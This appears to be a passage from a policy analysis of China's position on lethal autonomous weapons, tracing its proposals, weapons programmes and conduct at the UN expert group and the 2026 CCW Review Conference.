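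Bode and colleagues suggest that China worries less about robots escaping human control than about the United States, which many Chinese analysts regard as the leader in military AI, and that it supports a ban because one could keep such rivals in check. This motive is plausible, but the ban China proposes would be a poor way to restrain the United States, which has no known weapon with all five traits. The researchers also sat in on GGE meetings and saw no clear urgency in the Chinese delegation to push for a binding instrument. That is an impression, though it fits the phrase "could consider" in the working paper. They mistakenly cite the 2021 position paper for China's support of an agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons, but China proposed no such agreement in it.

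In a March 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako takes the ban to cover only weapons with all five traits, and concludes that China has drawn "a remarkably narrow line". He thinks this leaves room for supervised autonomy, where a machine selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can step in. The first column of the table supports this reading. He adds that IHL holds commanders responsible for unlawful attacks, but that it is harder to say who is responsible when a machine has done much of the choosing.

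Mako is less reliable on China's vocabulary. He says China demands "meaningful human control", which the Chinese government rejected in 2016, and "appropriate" human involvement. The 2022 paper uses neither adjective to describe the human role. Mako defines meaningful human control as sufficient human judgement and accountability over critical functions, particularly the choice of targets. A munition that picks its own targets would be unlikely to meet that standard, but it can meet China's. If China held to meaningful human control, its position would leave much less room for the supervised autonomy that Mako finds in it.

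He reports that China kept the same cumulative threshold in its contributions through the GGE's 2025 sessions. In a paper for the CCW's parties that November, China (2025) mentioned its position papers on military AI and on AI ethics, but neither the 2022 working paper nor its two classes. The omission is weak evidence that China changed its position, because China cited the position papers only as examples and devoted much of the document to landmines and other conventional weapons.

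### Chinese weapons and the five tests

Comparing China's stated positions with its weapons programmes is difficult partly because its diplomats and military use different terms. Kania (2020) pointed out in a paper for Brookings, an American think tank, that Chinese military strategists and scientists tend to write about "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" rather than "autonomous weapons". A programme can therefore be relevant to the GGE even if Chinese sources don't call it autonomous.

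The clearest evidence comes from the armed drones that China exports, such as the Wing Loong II and the CH-4. In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), Mako describes them as mainly remotely piloted, with autonomy limited to navigation and basic targeting functions. They meet only one of the five tests, lethality.

China's loitering munitions are closer to the cases in the table. Bode and colleagues list the CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43, which can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets. Their account doesn't establish that these munitions also attack targets without human approval. If they do, they belong in the table's first column while an operator can call them off, and in the second when the link to the operator fails.

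In March 2026, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation publicly demonstrated its Atlas drone swarm, in which one operator directed up to 96 fixed-wing drones. According to Mako, the company claimed that the drones' algorithms could distinguish targets, divide up tasks, adjust the formation and carry out precision strikes autonomously. The demonstration is documented, but the degree of autonomy is the company's own claim, and the company has a reason to exaggerate.

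If the claim is true, the operator probably does not approve each strike in a large attack. If all 96 drones found a target within the same minute, the operator would have less than two-thirds of a second for each. Atlas would still fall outside the ban, because an operator directs it and a swarm that distinguishes between targets does not kill indiscriminately in China's sense. Whether it would be acceptable depends on how well it distinguishes targets and whether the operator can always stop it, and a staged demonstration is a poor test of either.

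The GJ-11 "Sharp Sword", a stealth drone designed to fly alongside crewed aircraft, has reached operational testing. Mako describes it as highly autonomous in navigation, electronic warfare and strike missions, but leaves open who would authorise a strike. The result is probably the same as for Atlas, because nothing in his description suggests that nobody can stop the drone or that it attacks regardless of target. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, adds autonomous vehicles for combat support and robot dogs that run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Without a lethal payload, these fail the first test.

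Judging by their public descriptions, none of these programmes would therefore fall under China's proposed ban. China could have a secret weapon with all five traits, and it does not publish detailed procedures for its legal reviews of new weapons. Some indirect evidence suggests that China did not have a large hidden lead, at least in the early 2020s. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which defence experts discussed the obstacles to developing and deploying military AI.

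Mako acknowledges that other major powers also share little about the autonomous weapons they are building, but he considers Western legal reviews more institutionalised and more open to outside scrutiny. For instance, the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons was public, though it required "appropriate levels of human judgment" without prohibiting the weapons.

Even after a weapon has been used in combat, outsiders may be unable to tell how autonomous it was. Bode and colleagues cite the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. In 2021, a UN panel suggested that such munitions had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pushed the button. The same airframe could fit either account, so photographs of a Chinese drone would not show which of China's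 two classes it belonged to.

### What Chinese military writers say about control

The PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, regularly publishes articles affirming that machines will not replace commanders. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Lim found 45 articles in 2018 that explicitly gave a human commander the final say over operations that use AI, and 153 in 2025. Much of this increase came from the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share affirming the commander's authority rose from just under 5% to about 6%.

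Lim's analysis of keywords and nearby phrases can measure how often the newspaper repeats an idea, but not how seriously officers take it. The message is at least an institutional commitment, since everything in the newspaper is authorised. The usual justification is that only a human can bear the risks and responsibility of war. Articles make this case in operational terms more than twenty times as often as in terms of Party control. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio, because the Chinese military does not separate an officer's professional duty from Party control.

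A commander can also have final authority without controlling each attack. Lim finds that the PLA Daily accepts commanders delegating "bounded autonomy" as long as they can intervene. A general could send out a swarm to find and strike its own targets, keep the power to recall it, and meet the standards of both the newspaper and the 2022 working paper. In a November 2025 white paper quoted by Yuan, the Chinese government called for human control of all relevant weapon systems "to prevent unauthorized actions". The stated concern is that machines will act without orders, but an authorised attack can also kill the wrong people.

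Distrust of the technology may restrain the military more than these statements do. According to Yuan, Chinese analysts still have relatively little trust in AI and stress human intervention, especially in nuclear command, where they fear errors that nobody can explain and too little time to decide. But Lim cites American researchers who think the leadership may turn to AI decision-support software to make up for officers it does not fully trust. Purges had left only two members on China's top military commission by August 2026. The PLA Daily gives almost no support to the researchers' idea. Decision-support software carries no explosives, so it would not meet China's lethality criterion even if commanders relied on it to choose whom to attack.

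China's defence ministry took a stricter line in March 2026, when responding to reports about the American military's use of AI. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against "delegating life-and-death judgments to algorithms", according to MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026). Taken literally, this would rule out weapons that the working paper allows. In an interview with Radboud University, Qiao-Franco said it was very clear that no country wanted machines to make life-and-death decisions. She also described an existing munition that can track down a target, circle it and "decide when to strike". Under the 2022 scheme, that munition could be acceptable if it complied with IHL and someone could call it off.

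## China's diplomacy on military AI from late 2022 to November 2026

China's later documents mostly return to the general language of the 2021 position paper and omit the two classes of weapon. They often repeat some of the 2021 clauses but have dropped others, including the one on suspending weapons.

### Which clauses survived

On 16 November 2022, four months after the working paper on LAWS, Li Song submitted a position paper on AI ethics to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties. According to Xinhua (2022), the paper asked governments to prepare for worst cases, protect personal data and prohibit uses of AI that break laws or ethical standards. Most of this concerns civilian AI, and Xinhua's summary doesn't mention weapons, although China submitted the paper under a weapons treaty. As in 2021, China asked for "tiered and categorized management" and complained about restrictions on technology,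 which it now called "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". It also proposed an international agreement on AI ethics that would respect each country's way of governing AI.

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. According to *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the initiative called on all countries, "especially major countries", to adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude" toward military AI. This repeats the 2021 paper's call for prudence but omits its request that countries not seek absolute military advantage.

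The ministry repeated the request about military advantage in a document that China submitted in April 2025 to the UN Secretary-General, who was collecting states' views on military AI. This document is the fullest later version of the 2021 paper. China's paper for the CCW's parties that November is much less detailed.

| Request in the 2021 paper | April 2025 submission | November 2025 CCW paper |
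|---|---|---|
| No pursuit of absolute military advantage | Kept, for advantage sought "through AI" | Absent |
| Human control of relevant weapon systems | Kept, still with "must" | Absent |
| Efforts to ensure that humans can suspend those systems | Absent | Absent |
| No use of military AI to start wars or pursue hegemony | Kept | Absent |
| Compliance with IHL, less collateral harm | Kept | Kept |
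| Humans as the final subject of responsibility | Kept | Absent |
| Regulation by tiers | Kept, with tests based on levels of risk | Absent |
| No "overstretching" of national security | Softened: safeguards should not hinder "innovation and peaceful uses" | Absent |

The loss of the clause on suspension matters most, because suspension was the only concrete thing the 2021 paper said about control. The April 2025 submission does not explain what an army must be able to do to a weapon in order to control it. China instead offers a slogan, a "people-centered approach in military applications of AI", and says it is willing to discuss the concept further. China has stopped repeating the suspension requirement, but there is no sign that it has withdrawn it, and the requirement is still in its 2022 working paper.

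The gaps in the November 2025 paper are easier to explain. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that the parties' meeting that month lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, so delegations could not present their views in the room. China submitted its text late, and the published version is dated 27 November, about two weeks after the meeting was due to open. Its reference to the 2021 position paper suggests China still stands by that text. On LAWS, however, China asks only that the GGE continue its discussions and make "substantive progress as soon as possible", and does not mention a treaty.

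### The summits and the nuclear statement

Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about sixty states, including China and the United States, endorsed a short, non-binding call to action. China did not endorse the longer "blueprint for action" that about sixty states supported in Seoul in September 2024. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration of principles, but China and the United States did not.

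China thus endorsed the vaguest of the three texts and declined the two more detailed ones, though none of them was binding. It may simply prefer the UN, since in its April 2025 submission it asked states to support the UN "in fulfilling its due role". But the same sentence also welcomed other "inclusive platforms".

China's objection in Seoul was probably not to the blueprint's passage on nuclear weapons, which stressed human control and involvement in their use. Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Xi accepted much the same principle when he and US President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This went beyond the 2021 position paper, which does not mention nuclear command.

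The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could still interpret radar warnings, choose targets and recommend a launch to a leader who had minutes to respond. In the summer of 2026, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, said at Tsinghua University that countries broadly agreed on a stricter principle, that AI should be kept out of nuclear command and control altogether. China did not include even the narrower Lima principle in its April 2025 submission.

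Geiss also called a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current climate, as Yang (2026) reports in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*. He suggested that the United States and China discuss a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese military, told the same audience that the two countries should lead the rule-making rather than wait for Europe.

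### "When conditions are ripe"

China gave its clearest recent support for a treaty on LAWS in October 2024, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. In the *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), the delegation said states needed to negotiate a legally binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". This was more than China had asked for in 2021.

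The delegation did not explain what would make conditions ripe. It came closest in the next sentence, where it looked forward to consensus "by all parties" on "definition, characterization and scope". China had made a similar demand in 2016, that a definition come first. If the only condition is agreement on what LAWS are, other states can check whether they have met it. If China is also waiting until the other major military powers are willing to join, the United States and Russia decide when conditions are ripe, and China never has to refuse a treaty itself.

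China may have a genuine reason to wait for the other major powers. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so one without the United States and Russia would restrict China but not its rivals. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, makes the same argument for Japan, which would be bound while the weapons of its neighbours, including China, were not. But every military power can reason this way, in which case none would join first.

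### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The GGE partly met China's condition in 2026. Since 2024 it had been working on a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, that set out "elements" of a possible instrument.

In March 2026 the US delegation refused to accept the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations objected that this was too weak to protect civilians. Their objection was reasonable, because good faith depends on what the operator believes rather than on what the operator can make the weapon do. An officer who sincerely trusted a faulty targeting system might satisfy the American wording. Varella links the refusal to Washington's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that would not let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons without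 human oversight.

The group adopted its report by consensus in a session that began on 4 September and ran into the night. In the United Nations transcript of that day, Türkiye's delegate gives the text's wording as "control and human judgment". If the delegate quoted it exactly, "human" now modifies "judgment" and no longer "control", which may have been a concession to the United States. The phrase is not China's either, and in 2016 China had rejected "human judgement" as vague.

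The agreed elements describe LAWS as weapons combined with other technology that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and that can cause death. A weapon falls outside the description if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the time. In den Bosch explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also clarified that an officer who picks out a particular formation of tanks has chosen a specific group of targets. If the officer sets the weapon to look for tanks and it selects which ones to hit, the weapon counts as LAWS.

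The GGE's description of LAWS is far broader than China's 2018 definition, which listed five characteristics. It keeps lethality, meaning that the weapon can kill, and autonomy, but only in identifying, selecting and attacking targets rather than throughout the whole task. It drops the other three, so a weapon can have an off switch, distinguish soldiers from civilians and never learn anything in the field, and still count as LAWS. A loitering munition that picks its own targets while an operator stands by to call it off fits the GGE's description but not China's 2018 definition.

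China gave up less than this suggests, because it can accept a wide description of LAWS and still insist on the narrow ban it proposed in 2022. The description is also provisional. In den Bosch called it a "working characterization", and Türkiye stressed that it leaves future understandings open.

According to the report, states should use the weapons it covers under responsible human command and control. They should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much. The report also states, as China's 2021 paper does, that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. Neither document specifies which human is responsible.

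States should also make it possible to stop or neutralise the weapons, as far as is feasible. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was stricter, asking states to ensure that the weapons could be deactivated in time, or would destroy or disable themselves. The adopted wording lets an army argue that stopping a jammed munition was not feasible. China's 2022 paper asks for more here, since it accepts only systems that people can suspend at any time.

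The elements contain no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for one in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), arguing that such weapons would struggle to recognise soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also wanted to limit LAWS to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops, but a machine may not detect when it goes back to carrying civilians. The Red Cross's two proposals would have turned China's 2022 distinction between weapons used against equipment and weapons used against people into a rule.

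It is hard to tell how much China shaped the outcome. UNODA lists five working papers for the GGE's 2026 sessions, none from China, but delegations can also suggest wording during the sessions. Austria complained the following week that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

### China's response

Austria made the complaint at a preparatory meeting for the Seventh Review Conference, where it also called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. China took a position between the two. It welcomed the GGE report and favoured "new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies" (automatic transcript, United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026), but did not say whether the rules should be binding.

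A day later, China said it expected the conference to reach a "mutually acceptable mandate" through "consensus-based negotiations", according to the United Nations transcript of that session. China was referring to negotiations over the mandate, not a treaty. To be mutually acceptable, the mandate also had to satisfy Russia and the United States.

On 8 October, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the Chinese diplomat Sun Xiaobo accused the United States of being "obsessed with absolute strategic advantages". Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026) reports that Sun, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, was speaking about nuclear forces, alliances and the Golden Dome missile defence system. The report does not mention AI, and the phrase differs slightly from the one in the 2021 paper, but the speech still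 suggests what China means by seeking an absolute advantage. Missile defence can weaken a rival's ability to retaliate, so it fits China's argument about escalation well. Sun's reported examples were all American, so they don't show which Chinese programmes, if any, would count as seeking such an advantage.

Three weeks later, on 29 October, the same committee passed a resolution that called on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations on a LAWS instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, as it had on the General Assembly's first LAWS resolution in 2023. This request was more direct than the General Assembly's a year earlier, which had asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

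The abstention is the best evidence of how China interprets its own condition for negotiations. Eight weeks earlier, the GGE had agreed by consensus on a characterisation of LAWS, which China had said in 2024 it was looking forward to, yet China still did not support negotiations. It could reply that a working characterisation doesn't settle the definition or the scope of a ban, but that would mean that even an agreement among all 128 parties was not enough to make conditions ripe. However, China did not join the five states that voted no, and a resolution of this kind would not have bound it either way.

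### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with two incompatible proposals. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could update such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol within a year, with 25 days of meetings in 2027 to write it. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against.

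The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November. The parties endorsed the September elements and gave the GGE until 2028 to turn them into an instrument, by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". The decision does not use the word "negotiate", according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's account of the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11. In its 2028 report, the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will continue to meet for ten days a year.

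The new mandate is some progress because it covers a complete text, while the previous one covered only elements. But the parties put off the question that divided them, and the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. The conference was too divided to adopt its own agenda or rules of procedure.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, attributes the failure to get a negotiating mandate to Russia. Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames big arms producers "like the US and Russia". The final document does not name the states that objected. Neither the reports nor the document shows what China argued for that week. The outcome fits the "mutually acceptable mandate" China had asked for in September, but every other party also accepted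 the outcome, including those that had wanted much more.

The GGE starts work on the instrument on 1 March 2027. Because the group decides by consensus, China could block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028. It could also allow the recommendation but not join the protocol. By May 2026, 17 of the CCW's 128 parties had not joined the blinding laser protocol.
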